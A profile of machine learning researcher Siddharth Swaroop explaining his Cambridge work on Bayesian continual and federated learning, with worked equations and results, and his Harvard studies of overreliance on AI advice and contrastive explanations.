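# Siddharth Swaroop: from continual learning at Cambridge to human-AI interaction and AI governance at Harvard

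## Who is Siddharth Swaroop, and what path has his career taken?

Siddharth Swaroop is a machine learning researcher who trained at the University of Cambridge and joined Harvard University as a postdoctoral fellow in July 2022. At Cambridge he worked on neural networks that keep learning from new data without losing what they learned before. At Harvard he added experiments on people who make decisions with advice from AI, and since late 2024 he has also written on AI governance, including who is liable for harm that AI agents cause.

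Swaroop describes his focus as "understanding and adapting knowledge in machine learning models", which for him includes both designing more efficient learning methods and studying how adapting a model affects people and society. Apart from his doctoral thesis, every publication in his *Curriculum Vitae* (from 2024 or earlier) has co-authors.

### Cambridge, 2013 to 2022

Swaroop took a BA and an MEng at Churchill College, Cambridge, between 2013 and 2017. In October 2017 he began a PhD in engineering in the university's Machine Learning Group, part of its Computational and Biological Learning lab. Richard Turner supervised the PhD and Carl Rasmussen advised on it. Turner, a Cambridge professor, works on probabilistic machine learning, in which models produce a measure of uncertainty along with their predictions. Most of Swaroop's papers with Turner are about making the calculations this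 requires feasible for neural networks.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for Swaroop's doctorate through a training partnership with Cambridge. He also held an Honorary Vice-Chancellor's Award from the Cambridge Trust, and Microsoft Research gave him a $15,000 PhD award in 2020. He says he was instrumental in winning a £100,000 gift to his research group from the chip designer ARM for work on Bayesian neural networks.

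In a profile from his student years, the University of Cambridge describes his aim as developing large-scale algorithms that learn in sequence without going back to past data, keep users' data private and take account of uncertainty. Learning in sequence is known as *continual learning*, which means training a model on data that arrive over time, without full access to the earlier data. For example, an email provider has to update its spam filter as new scams appear each week, but it may have deleted last year's messages for privacy or to save storage, so its engineers have to work from the new mail. If the provider kept every message, they could retrain the filter from scratch, but this would take more computation each time.

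Neural networks handle this badly. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that turn an input into an output, and different tasks usually share the same weights. Training on new data changes the weights to reduce the error on that data, and the standard procedure doesn't protect the values that an older task needs. The result is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of performance on old tasks when a network trains on new ones. For example, a photo app that can tell cats from dogs may start to label cats as birds after a week of training only on birds, whereas a person who learns about birds can still recognize a cat.

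Swaroop took a Bayesian approach at Cambridge, which represents what a model has learned as a probability distribution over its possible weights, whereas ordinary training settles on a single set of them. The *prior* is the distribution before the model is trained on some data, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. For example, someone who has just moved house might guess that the walk to the station takes ten to twenty minutes (the prior), then narrow the guess to thirteen or fourteen after a week of walking it (the posterior).

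Bayesian inference is appealing for continual learning because the posterior from the old data becomes the prior for the new data, so the old data can be discarded. In principle this would completely solve forgetting, because an exact posterior retains all the information the old data contain about the weights.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network of useful size. *Variational inference* replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, which is easier to work with but loses some detail. This loss is a particular problem in continual learning, where each approximate posterior serves as the next prior, so errors can build up. Several of Swaroop's doctoral papers try to improve these approximations. He finished his doctorate in 2022 with a thesis titled *Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks*.

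*Federated learning*, the other large topic of the Cambridge years, means training one shared model on data that stay on many separate devices or at separate institutions. For example, a phone keyboard can learn to suggest the next word this way. Each phone trains on its owner's messages and sends back an update to the shared model, but the messages never leave the phone. As in continual learning, the training algorithm never gets all the data at once. In a 2018 paper, Thang Bui, Cuong Nguyen, Swaroop and Turner treat both problems within a single framework.

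An early University of Cambridge profile mentions Swaroop's interest in combining Bayesian algorithms with differential privacy, a technique that adds enough random noise to a calculation that no one person's data can change the result by much. One reason to use it is that updates from a phone can still leak information about its owner.

Swaroop co-supervised four master's projects at Cambridge, at least two of which contributed to publications. Mrinank Sharma's 2018–19 project on differential privacy preceded a joint workshop paper on private federated learning, which Michael Hutchinson, another of the four students, also co-wrote. Noel Loo's 2019–20 project on continual learning led to a paper at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

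### Microsoft and RIKEN

Swaroop spent two summers of his PhD as an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, both times working on a system for building a large knowledge base, a store of facts that software can look up. In 2018 he worked with Martin Kukla and John Winn to improve the system. By 2021 language models had become good enough to try on the same problem, and he, Pavel Myshkov and Tom Minka looked at ways to use BERT and GPT-3, two early examples. The internships don't seem to have led to publications, since none of these four researchers is a co-author on his listed papers.

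Two short stays in Japan had a much greater effect on Swaroop's career. In April 2019 and February 2020, he spent three weeks each time at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project in Tokyo, at the invitation of Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan. Khan leads the centre's Approximate Bayesian Inference team, which develops the kind of method that Swaroop was using at Cambridge. AISTATS's *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics 2025 Organizing Committee* lists Khan as one of two program chairs of that year's conference on AI and statistics. A joint preprint followed each visit within about two months, one on Bayesian training for large networks in June 2019 and one on continual learning in April 2020. Both became papers at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, where Khan and Swaroop published a third paper in 2021 as the only two authors.

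The collaboration continued after Swaroop's PhD. Swaroop returned to Tokyo as an invited speaker in June 2023 and June 2024 for workshops on Bayes-duality, a research project by Khan's team with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

### Harvard since July 2022

Swaroop gave a talk on his continual learning research to Finale Doshi-Velez's group at Harvard between April and June 2021, and joined the group in July 2022. Doshi-Velez leads the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab, which applies probabilistic methods to decisions that involve both people and AI, often in health and wellness. The lab also works on model interpretability, accountability and what responsible AI regulation might look like. The mathematics would have been familiar to a newcomer from Turner's group, but the research now treated people as decision-makers, whereas at Cambridge they had mostly been the source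 of the data.

In much of this work, the AI system offers *AI assistance*, meaning advice or an explanation shown to a person who then makes the final decision. One danger is *overreliance*, which is accepting the advice when it is wrong, as when a driver follows satellite navigation onto a road despite a sign that it is closed. Because of overreliance, the AI system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a person will do with its help. Telling people to trust the system less doesn't solve the problem, because they may then ignore good advice. Swaroop has run user studies on this with Doshi-Velez, Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos, starting with a workshop paper in July 2023.

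His co-authors changed with the move. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Siddharth Swaroop*, which runs to October 2025, lists six conference papers from 2019 to 2021, five of them with Turner and three with Khan. It lists no conference papers from 2022 or 2023, though two journal papers from his Cambridge collaborations came out in 2023. The five conference papers from 2024 and 2025 are all with Doshi-Velez, and three of them are about people who make decisions with AI help.

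Swaroop has continued some work in his earlier field alongside the new one. One of those five papers, *Connecting Federated ADMM to Bayes* (Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez, 2025), links two separate approaches to federated learning. The US National Science Foundation supported the work. Another preprint on the topic followed in June 2025, with Thomas Möllenhoff as first author.

Swaroop's third and most recent subject is *technical AI governance*. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, by Soder and Wei, uses the term for the technical side of governing AI well, which includes building safeguards, evaluating models and controlling who can access them. Car emissions rules need the same kind of technical support, because a legal limit on exhaust fumes does little until engineers can measure them reliably and someone designs a test that manufacturers can't game. Swaroop describes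 his own part as translating AI policies into technical requirements for machine learning systems. His first papers directly about law and policy were two on AI agents and liability at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. In July 2025 he was one of eight organisers, including Bucknall and Soder, of the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025).

Swaroop lists the Harvard fellowship as his current post on his homepage. The newest item in the page's news section is from May 2025, so that is the latest date at which we can confidently say he held the fellowship.

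### Editing and organising

Swaroop has also done a fair amount of the unpaid work that keeps an academic field running. In December 2022, a few months into the fellowship, he organised a workshop on continual learning at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning, where he also mentored other participants. In 2023 he handled pre-registered papers for an online conference of ContinualAI, a community of researchers on the subject. (Pre-registration means that authors submit the plan of an experiment before they run it.)

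His longest connection of this kind is with Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference (AABI), a series of meetings. The earliest paper on his list, written with Turner, appeared there in 2017, when AABI was still a workshop at a larger conference. He reviewed submissions in most of the following years, and by 2025 he and James Allingham of Google DeepMind were its two program chairs.

The organisers of AABI's *7th Symposium on Advances of Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), held in Singapore on 29 April, widened its scope from approximate inference to probabilistic machine learning in general. They particularly sought work connecting this field with others, including AI safety. Khan gave the first invited talk. Allingham and Swaroop edited the *Proceedings of the 7th Symposium on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), a volume of seven papers published on 27 July in Proceedings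 of Machine Learning Research. The papers range from decision trees with uncertainty estimates to a faster way of fitting approximate posteriors.

The meeting kept its wider scope. In February 2026 the organisers renamed it the Symposium on Probabilistic Machine Learning (Trapp, 2026, *ProbML 2026 (former AABI) call for papers announcement*) and moved it alongside that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

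## How did his Cambridge research help neural networks learn without forgetting?

Swaroop and his co-authors developed penalties that limit how far a network moves from what it learned before while it trains on new data. The earlier methods penalise changes to the network's weights, and the later ones penalise changes to its predictions on a few stored examples. On small image problems, these penalties removed most of the forgetting. The last of the Cambridge methods, the K-prior, can exactly reproduce the result of full retraining for some simple models, though not for deep networks. Most of the tests gave the network information about which task it was facing, which makes forgetting much easier to avoid.

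All of this work starts from the Bayesian rule for learning in sequence. If D₁, D₂ and so on are batches of data and w stands for the network's weights, then

p(w | D₁…Dₜ) ∝ p(Dₜ | w) × p(w | D₁…Dₜ₋₁)

The last term is the old posterior, now used as the prior. The term p(Dₜ | w) measures how well the weights w predict the new batch. The ∝ sign means that the product is not yet a probability distribution. To make it one, we have to divide it by its total over every possible setting of the weights. With one weight, this total is a sum along a line, but with a million weights it is an integral in a million dimensions. That is too hard to compute exactly, so neural networks need an approximation.

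### Variational continual learning

Cuong Nguyen, Yingzhen Li, Thang Bui and Richard Turner proposed one in *Variational Continual Learning* (2017). Their method, VCL, gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a variance. After batch t, it picks the set of curves qₜ that maximises

E[log p(Dₜ | w)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first term is an average over weights drawn from qₜ and rewards good predictions on the new data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new curves have moved from the old ones. The penalty for moving a weight is large if the earlier tasks left it with a narrow curve. It is small if the curve is wide, because those tasks didn't depend on the weight's exact value.

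Swaroop, Bui, Nguyen and Turner got better results from the same objective in *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), which they had first presented at a 2018 workshop. The crucial change was to train for much longer, because progress that seemed to have stalled was only very slow. They also started each task from small random means and small variances, and estimated the average with less noise.

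Their two benchmarks come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In split MNIST, the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on for five tasks. Average accuracy after the last task rose from 97.0% to 98.5%. In permuted MNIST, every task uses all ten digits but scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. Accuracy after ten tasks rose from 90% to 93%, compared with 97% for the same network trained on all the data together. A final round of training on a small random sample of old images raised accuracy to 94.6%.

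They found that the split MNIST network was using only about one of its 200 hidden units per task. The objective had effectively switched off the others, and removing them didn't change any predictions. They saw this as mostly good because it left capacity free for later tasks, but it later turned out to be a problem.

### One objective for two rival methods

The best-known alternative to VCL was elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC settles on a single value for each weight and attaches a kind of spring to it, which is stiffer if the weight mattered more to earlier tasks. Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, showed that the two methods are closely related. Their version, GVCL, multiplies the penalty in VCL by a number β between 0 and 1:

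E[log p(Dₜ | w)] − β KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

Setting β to 1 gives VCL. As β shrinks, the bell curves get narrower, until each one collapses to a single value. We might expect the penalty to disappear along the way, but narrower curves make any movement between them more expensive, in proportion to 1/β, and this cancels the β in front. What remains, as a function of the new weights μₜ, is

log p(Dₜ | μₜ) − ½ (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)ᵀ (H₁ + … + Hₜ₋₁) (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)

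Each H measures how sharply the loss on an earlier task rises as the weights move away from their trained values. This is the objective of online EWC, a version of EWC that keeps one running penalty for all past tasks. Online EWC usually also multiplies the penalty by a strength λ, which the full GVCL objective includes. Loo and colleagues used β between 0.05 and 0.2 in their experiments.

They also found that once the first task has switched a unit off, it tends to stay off, so later tasks can't use it. To fix this, they added FiLM layers, which use a few extra numbers per task to scale and shift each unit's output. A task can then switch off a unit through its own FiLM numbers and leave the shared weights free for other tasks.

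The table gives average accuracy after the last task. Easy-CHASY consists of handwritten symbols, with only 16 training examples per class. Split CIFAR has six tasks made from small colour photographs, and the mixed vision benchmark has eight image datasets. HAT is a competing method that learns which units each task may use.

| Method | Easy-CHASY | Split CIFAR | Mixed vision |
|---|---|---|---|
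| VCL | 78.4% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| Online EWC | 73.4% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| GVCL | 88.9% | 70.6% | 49.0% |
| GVCL with FiLM layers | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| HAT | 82.6% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

GVCL without FiLM layers did worse than online EWC on the two larger benchmarks, although in theory it should do at least as well because it includes online EWC as a limiting case. The authors think the objective is harder to optimise when β is small. On larger problems, the method's success seems to owe more to the FiLM layers than to the unified objective. The full method's one clear advantage over HAT on mixed vision was that its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for HAT.

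### Protecting predictions

Penalties on weights have a more basic weakness, which is that very different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, if two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, many weights change but the output stays the same. A small change to a sensitive weight, on the other hand, can ruin an old task. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, therefore replaced the weight penalty with a penalty on changes to the network's outputs. Checking the outputs on all the old data would be too expensive, so their method, FROMP, stores a few examples from each task. Training on task t then minimises

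N ℓₜ(w) + ½τ Σₛ [mₛ(w) − mₛ,old]ᵀ Kₛ⁻¹ [mₛ(w) − mₛ,old]

Here N ℓₜ(w) is the ordinary loss on the new task's N examples. The sum runs over the earlier tasks s, and mₛ(w) lists the network's current predictions on the examples stored from task s, while mₛ,old lists its predictions before the new task began. The matrix Kₛ records how uncertain the old predictions were and how they vary together, so changing a confident prediction is penalized more than changing an uncertain one. The number τ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

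Pan and colleagues choose the examples by ranking them on how sharply the loss curves as the network's output changes. With two classes, this score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. An image that the network puts at 50% scores 0.25, and one at 99% scores about 0.01. FROMP keeps the images with the highest scores, the borderline cases that a small change in the network could cause it to misclassify.

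FROMP reached 94.9% on permuted MNIST and 99.0% on split MNIST, but randomly chosen examples did almost as well on both. Choosing examples carefully made much more difference on split CIFAR when memory was very small. With a memory size of ten, FROMP averaged 70%, compared with 45% for random examples. With a larger memory, it did as well on the last three of the six tasks as a network trained on all the tasks together.

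### K-priors

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, then combined penalties on weights and outputs under a single principle. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each change to the weights. If a penalty has the same gradient as the loss on the missing data, training with the penalty will lead to the same weights as retraining on everything. Their K-prior tries to reconstruct that gradient:

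K(w) = Σ ℓ(old prediction, new prediction) + ½δ‖w − w∗‖²

The sum runs over the stored inputs, w∗ is the old model's weights, and δ is the strength of the penalty on large weights in the original training. The old model's predictions take the place of the true labels.

We can check this by hand on a model with one weight, y = wx. Suppose we fit it by ridge regression, which minimises half the squared error plus a penalty of ½w², and that the old data are the points (1, 1) and (2, 3). The best weight is

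w∗ = (1×1 + 2×3) / (1² + 2² + 1) = 7/6

Now a new point arrives, (1, 2). Retraining on all three points gives (7 + 2)/(6 + 1) = 9/7, or about 1.286.

Suppose instead that we have lost the old labels and kept only the inputs, 1 and 2. The old model predicts 7/6 and 7/3 for them. The K-prior is then

½(w − 7/6)² + ½(2w − 7/3)² + ½(w − 7/6)²

and its gradient is 6w − 7. The gradient of the original loss was (w − 1) + 2(2w − 3) + w, which is also 6w − 7. The new point adds w − 2, so the best weight solves 7w = 9, and we get 9/7 again.

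If we keep only x = 2, the K-prior's gradient becomes 5(w − 7/6) and the answer is 47/36, or about 1.306. This is slightly too high because the weaker penalty lets the new point change the weight more. It is still better than ordinary replay, which trains on the stored point (2, 3) with its true label and gives 4/3, or about 1.333. The K-prior does better because w∗ and the old model's predictions still carry information from the discarded point.

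The stored inputs need no labels, so they don't have to be real data. In this example, a single invented input at √5 would give exactly 9/7, because its square, 5, equals 1² + 2².

Khan and Swaroop prove that the match is exact for all generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, as long as the K-prior stores every old input. Deep networks lose this property even with every input stored. In the model y = wx, a small change in w always changes the prediction at x = 2 by twice as much. In a deep network, the effect of one weight on a prediction depends on the other weights, so it shifts as training goes on. The K-prior's gradient then differs from the true one by a leftover term,

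Σ ∇f(xᵢ) rᵢ + δw∗

where rᵢ is the old model's error on example i and ∇f(xᵢ) is the current sensitivity of that prediction to the weights. At w∗ this term is zero, because the old training had finished there. In a linear model the sensitivities never change, so it stays at zero. In a deep network they drift as the weights move away from w∗, and the term generally stops being zero.

In practice K-priors still worked well on small problems, where they often matched full retraining while storing 2–10% of the old data. Khan and Swaroop used them to add data, remove data, change the regulariser and change the network's architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, K-priors beat replay but did clearly worse than full retraining, even with half the old data stored. Softening the old model's predictions narrowed the gap. According to the paper's statement of contributions,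 Khan came up with the general principle, and Swaroop derived a version of the main theorem with some help from Khan and ran all the experiments.

A 2023 follow-up by Erik Daxberger, Swaroop, Khan and others combined two kinds of replay with a weight penalty, again to reconstruct past gradients. According to the abstract on Swaroop's *Publications* page, the method reached over 80% of the performance of training on all the data at once, while keeping under 10% of the past data in memory. The benchmarks included ImageNet-1000, which is much larger than anything in the earlier papers. This is progress, but the 80% is relative to full training. If full training gave 70% accuracy, 80% of that would be 56%.

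Swaroop's 2022 thesis brings together the Cambridge work on continual learning. He returned to the subject as joint lead author of a 2024 book chapter, *Lifelong Learning for Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Principles*. In 2025, *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* extended the K-prior idea to a broader family of posteriors.

### Were the tests too easy?

In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018), Farquhar and Gal argued that the standard benchmarks made methods like VCL look better than they were. In the usual form of split MNIST, the network has a separate set of outputs for each task, so when given a 1, it only has to choose between 0 and 1. With one shared set of outputs for all ten digits, it might answer 7 because it was trained on sevens more recently.

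They ran the original VCL on this harder version. Without stored examples, it forgot every task except the latest, and so did EWC. They also criticised permuted MNIST because its scrambled images look nothing like those from earlier tasks. In real applications, new situations often resemble old ones, which is when a network makes confident mistakes.

Much of this applies to Swaroop's papers too. The improved split MNIST results use separate outputs for each task, and GVCL's FiLM layers need to know the task at test time. FROMP's main experiments mark the boundaries between tasks, although an appendix describes a statistical test that can detect them. In *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, Swaroop and his co-authors argue that permuted MNIST mainly tests a network's capacity, and they recommend using small networks and at least ten tasks.

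Known tasks are sometimes realistic. A factory camera, for example, may well receive a label for the product line it is inspecting. K-priors also partly meet the objection, since one experiment used them to add every image of the digit 9 to a classifier that sorts digits into odd and even, with the same output throughout. But this was a single update, whereas Farquhar and Gal ask for a sequence of more than two tasks. They also point out that methods that store even a few real examples may break privacy laws.

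Better approximations can't fix everything either, because even exact Bayesian updating can do poorly on old tasks if the model describes the data badly. The networks in these experiments are also tiny compared with today's language models, so the results from 2018 to 2023 are best read as evidence about the principles, with little bearing on how well the same penalties would work in a current large model.

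### Larger networks and scattered data

Swaroop also worked on making Bayesian training practical for bigger networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with a variational method called VOGN. Its update rule resembles that of Adam, a standard training algorithm, so they could use many of the usual techniques for training deep networks. VOGN reached 67.38% accuracy, compared with 66.39% for Adam and 67.79% for stochastic gradient descent, the other standard choice. Each pass through the data took 76 seconds instead of 44, but the network's confidence was a good guide to how often it was right.

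His work on federated learning uses the same Bayesian rule, but with data spread across devices instead of across time. In partitioned variational inference, the 2018 framework with Bui, Nguyen and Turner, each device k represents its data with a compact factor tₖ(w), called a site. The server multiplies the prior by all the sites to get an approximate posterior. To improve its site, a device removes the old one from the product, learns from its real data and sends back the difference.

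Two further papers added differential privacy. According to the abstracts in *Publications*, moderately private logistic regression models in a 2019 paper led by Mrinank Sharma performed about as well as non-private ones trained on pooled data. A 2023 paper led by Mikko Heikkilä compared places to add the noise that protects privacy. Adding it during each device's training worked for simple and complex models if every device had enough data, while adding it to updates of the shared model worked best for fairly simple models.

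At Harvard, Swaroop connected this framework to the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an optimisation technique from the 1970s that many federated algorithms use. In ADMM, each device trains its own copy of the model, with weights wₖ, and keeps a running correction vₖ. After each round it updates the correction according to how far its copy differs from the shared weights w:

vₖ ← vₖ + ρ(wₖ − w)

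The corrections gradually bring the copies into agreement. Swaroop and colleagues showed that if partitioned variational inference uses bell curves of a fixed width, each site reduces to a correction of this form. They used this link to find ways to improve ADMM. A version that also learns the widths, FedLap-Cov, beat FedDyn, the strongest ADMM-style method, by 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points in four of the test settings.

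In another version, which borrows from K-priors, each device also sends its predictions on a few inputs that the server can see. This often helped early in training, but in the experiments each device sent the server one or two real examples per class, which breaks the strictest rule of federated learning. The authors left this version out of their test on hospital heart data for that reason.

The match with ADMM was close but inexact because the server's step was different. Swaroop and Thomas Möllenhoff, who contributed equally, closed this gap with Doshi-Velez and colleagues in *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025). They use natural gradients, which account for the shape of the probability distribution, and add a term to the server's step that keeps the shared model near the devices' models. ADMM is then a special case with fixed-width curves, if we approximate the average loss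 over each curve by the loss at its centre.

Letting the widths vary gives a new algorithm, IVON-ADMM. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reached 46.6% accuracy after 100 rounds with the data split unevenly over ten devices. The older methods all reached just under 40%. IVON-ADMM runs about as fast as they do, but each message is twice as long as in ordinary ADMM. The paper lists Swaroop's affiliation as University College London, so he had probably left Harvard by the time it was finished.

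## What did his Harvard studies find about people who decide with AI help?

Swaroop and his co-authors found that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice from AI, and that hiding doubtful advice helps those most inclined to accept it. Adapting the help to the person and the question often raised accuracy, though not for everyone. Helping people decide better on their own was harder, although one kind of explanation achieved this in a short experiment. Most of the evidence comes from online participants who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, with a simulated AI whose mistakes the researchers had planned.

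A doctor in a busy emergency department who still works through every case from scratch saves little time by using AI advice, but one who never checks the advice will also accept its mistakes. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that studies have usually found that a person working with an AI system does worse than the AI system alone, often because people follow its mistakes. Researchers had earlier expected *complementarity*, which means that the two do better together than either would alone.

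### Medicine for aliens

To study this, Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and Doshi-Velez asked participants to act as doctors and treat as many sick aliens as they could. Each alien has a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and the participant has to prescribe one medicine. One alien, for example, is thirsty and vomiting, with bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Slightly simplified, its rules include these:

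- brain fog → low blood pressure
- brain fog → broken bones
- migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure → tranquilizers
- broken bones, thirst and vomiting → vitamins

Tranquilizers and vitamins are both valid, but tranquilizers are the best answer because they use four of the observed symptoms and vitamins use only three. The best medicine scores 1, a valid but weaker one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0. The AI system recommends a medicine and gives a reason, such as "low blood pressure", which the participant can check against the rules.

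Because the setting was invented, people with no medical training could do the task, and nobody had an advantage from prior knowledge. The researchers could also control how hard each puzzle was and when the AI system was wrong. They set the system to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Someone who copied every recommendation would score about 70%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of weaker or wrong recommendations that a participant copied.

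### What time pressure changed

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. People who had worked under a timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked through a single 20-minute block, either with timers or without. One timer covered the whole block, and the other allowed a minute per alien but only turned red when the minute ran out.

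Some participants had no help. Some saw the recommendation along with the puzzle (AI-before). Others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change (AI-after). The rest saw a random mix. The table gives the averages without the timers, then with them.

| Assistance | Score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-before | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
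| AI-after | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without the timers, there were no significant differences between the three kinds of help. With them, AI-before was about 14 seconds faster per alien than AI-after, with similar scores, so it looks like the better choice for people in a hurry. But they scored 74%, only about four points more than if they had copied all the AI's advice, and they accepted well over half of the bad advice. Whether the saved time is worth it depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a points score for treating aliens doesn't measure.

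Without timers, people followed bad AI-before advice more often if they saw this kind of help only some of the time, as in the random mix. Earlier researchers had called this the scarcity effect. If a system withholds some of its advice, people may scrutinize the rest less. The effect disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

People also differed a lot. The researchers split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and someone's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last ten. The less overreliant half scored higher than both the AI system and the people with no help, but the more overreliant half didn't. This comparison is partly circular, because copying bad answers lowers a person's score by definition. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, grouping people by the first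 half of the session and scoring them on the second, and found much the same pattern.

An exploratory analysis suggested that overreliers and other participants need different help. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers in the mixed condition scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The others did about equally well with both and were faster with AI-before.

### Adapting to the person

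In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions, in which the AI gives a wrong answer on purpose, to see who copied it. In an experiment with 147 people, two probes were enough to identify overreliers with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality scores didn't improve the prediction.

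In the main experiment, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes, and then the AI help changed. Under the personalised policy, overreliers saw advice immediately if the AI was certain and got none if it was uncertain. The others saw advice immediately in most cases, even when the AI was uncertain, because they had tended to check it. The researchers compared this policy with AI-before on every puzzle, a random mix, and the policy designed for the opposite group.

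Overreliers with the personalised policy scored three percentage points above the AI system's own accuracy. They scored three points below it with AI-before or the opposite group's policy, and ten points below it with the random mix. The policy made no significant difference to the accuracy of the other participants, or to the average across all participants.

It also slowed the less overreliant group down, to 51 seconds per alien compared with 44 for AI-before. People in this group who saw a random mix throughout seemed to learn to check the advice, and copied wrong answers 18% of the time, compared with 41% for those who moved to the personalised policy. The researchers think the first few minutes shape how people use advice for the rest of the session.

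The benefit for overreliers would probably be smaller outside the laboratory. The policy could hide every wrong answer from them because the AI system in this experiment was "uncertain" exactly when its answer was wrong, but a trained model is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. Swaroop and colleagues also note that probes may be hard to use in practice, since a doctor would know that a patient was fake.

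### Explanations that teach

A person can make good decisions with advice and still learn nothing from it, so Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and skill separately in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They replaced the earlier task about aliens with one that has real facts to learn, in which participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person.

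One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists all the reasons why pilates suits her. A contrastive explanation is meant to address the mistake the reader was about to make, so it starts with resistance training, which many people would choose, and compares it with pilates. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

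The system does this with two models, one with weights learned from an exercise expert's choices and the other with weights learned from ordinary people's choices. It compares the models' top choices and passes any differences in intensity, goals or preferences to GPT-4, which writes them up. The researchers controlled which recommendations were wrong so that the system was right 71.4% of the time.

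The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with their assigned form of help (or none), and then five more alone. After allowing for differences in the first test, the average scores on the last one were:

- 32% with no AI help
- 39% with ordinary explanations
- 47% with contrastive explanations based on a predicted choice
- 41% with contrastive explanations based on a random choice
- 43% with contrastive explanations of the person's own first answer

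The predicted-choice version outperformed ordinary explanations by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or less than half a question per person on a five-question test. It is unclear how much of the gain came from anticipating the reader's mistake, because the difference between predicted and random choices was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that even a random exercise from their list was a fairly sensible alternative.

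During the assisted questions, people were about as accurate with predicted-choice explanations (56%) as with ordinary ones (58%). Overreliance was 58% with both. When the advice was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. One likely reason is that the explanation then compared the AI system's choice with an even worse alternative, which made the bad advice look good.

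Contrastive explanations improved people's skill without making them better at catching errors. They also worked better for people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking. The last test came immediately after the assisted questions, so nobody knows whether the gains would last a week.

### Learning which help to give

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used data to work out which kind of help to give each person and when. Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. The offline version learns from a fixed set of past records, so it doesn't have to experiment on people as it learns.

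The task was again about exercise, but with a choice between two sets of activities. At each question, the *state* describes the situation with five facts:

- whether the person generally enjoys thinking hard, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition
- which of four concepts the question tests, such as safety
- whether the AI system is right
- how well the person has done on that concept so far
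- how well they did on an initial test

The first, third, fourth and fifth facts each have two possible values, so there are 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states. The *action* is the kind of help. The system can give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals the recommendation on demand. The *reward* is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

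The researchers first collected records from 142 people who received different kinds of help more or less at random. The algorithm then gave each pair of state s and action a a score, Q(s, a), and repeatedly updated it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of each update, s′ is the next state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. For accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so the score moves towards the average accuracy of people who got that help in that state. For example, if people in one state were right 80% of the time with a recommendation and 55% of the time without help, the recommendation would get the higher score, and the learned policy would show it in that state. For learning, they set γ to 0.99, so later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones.

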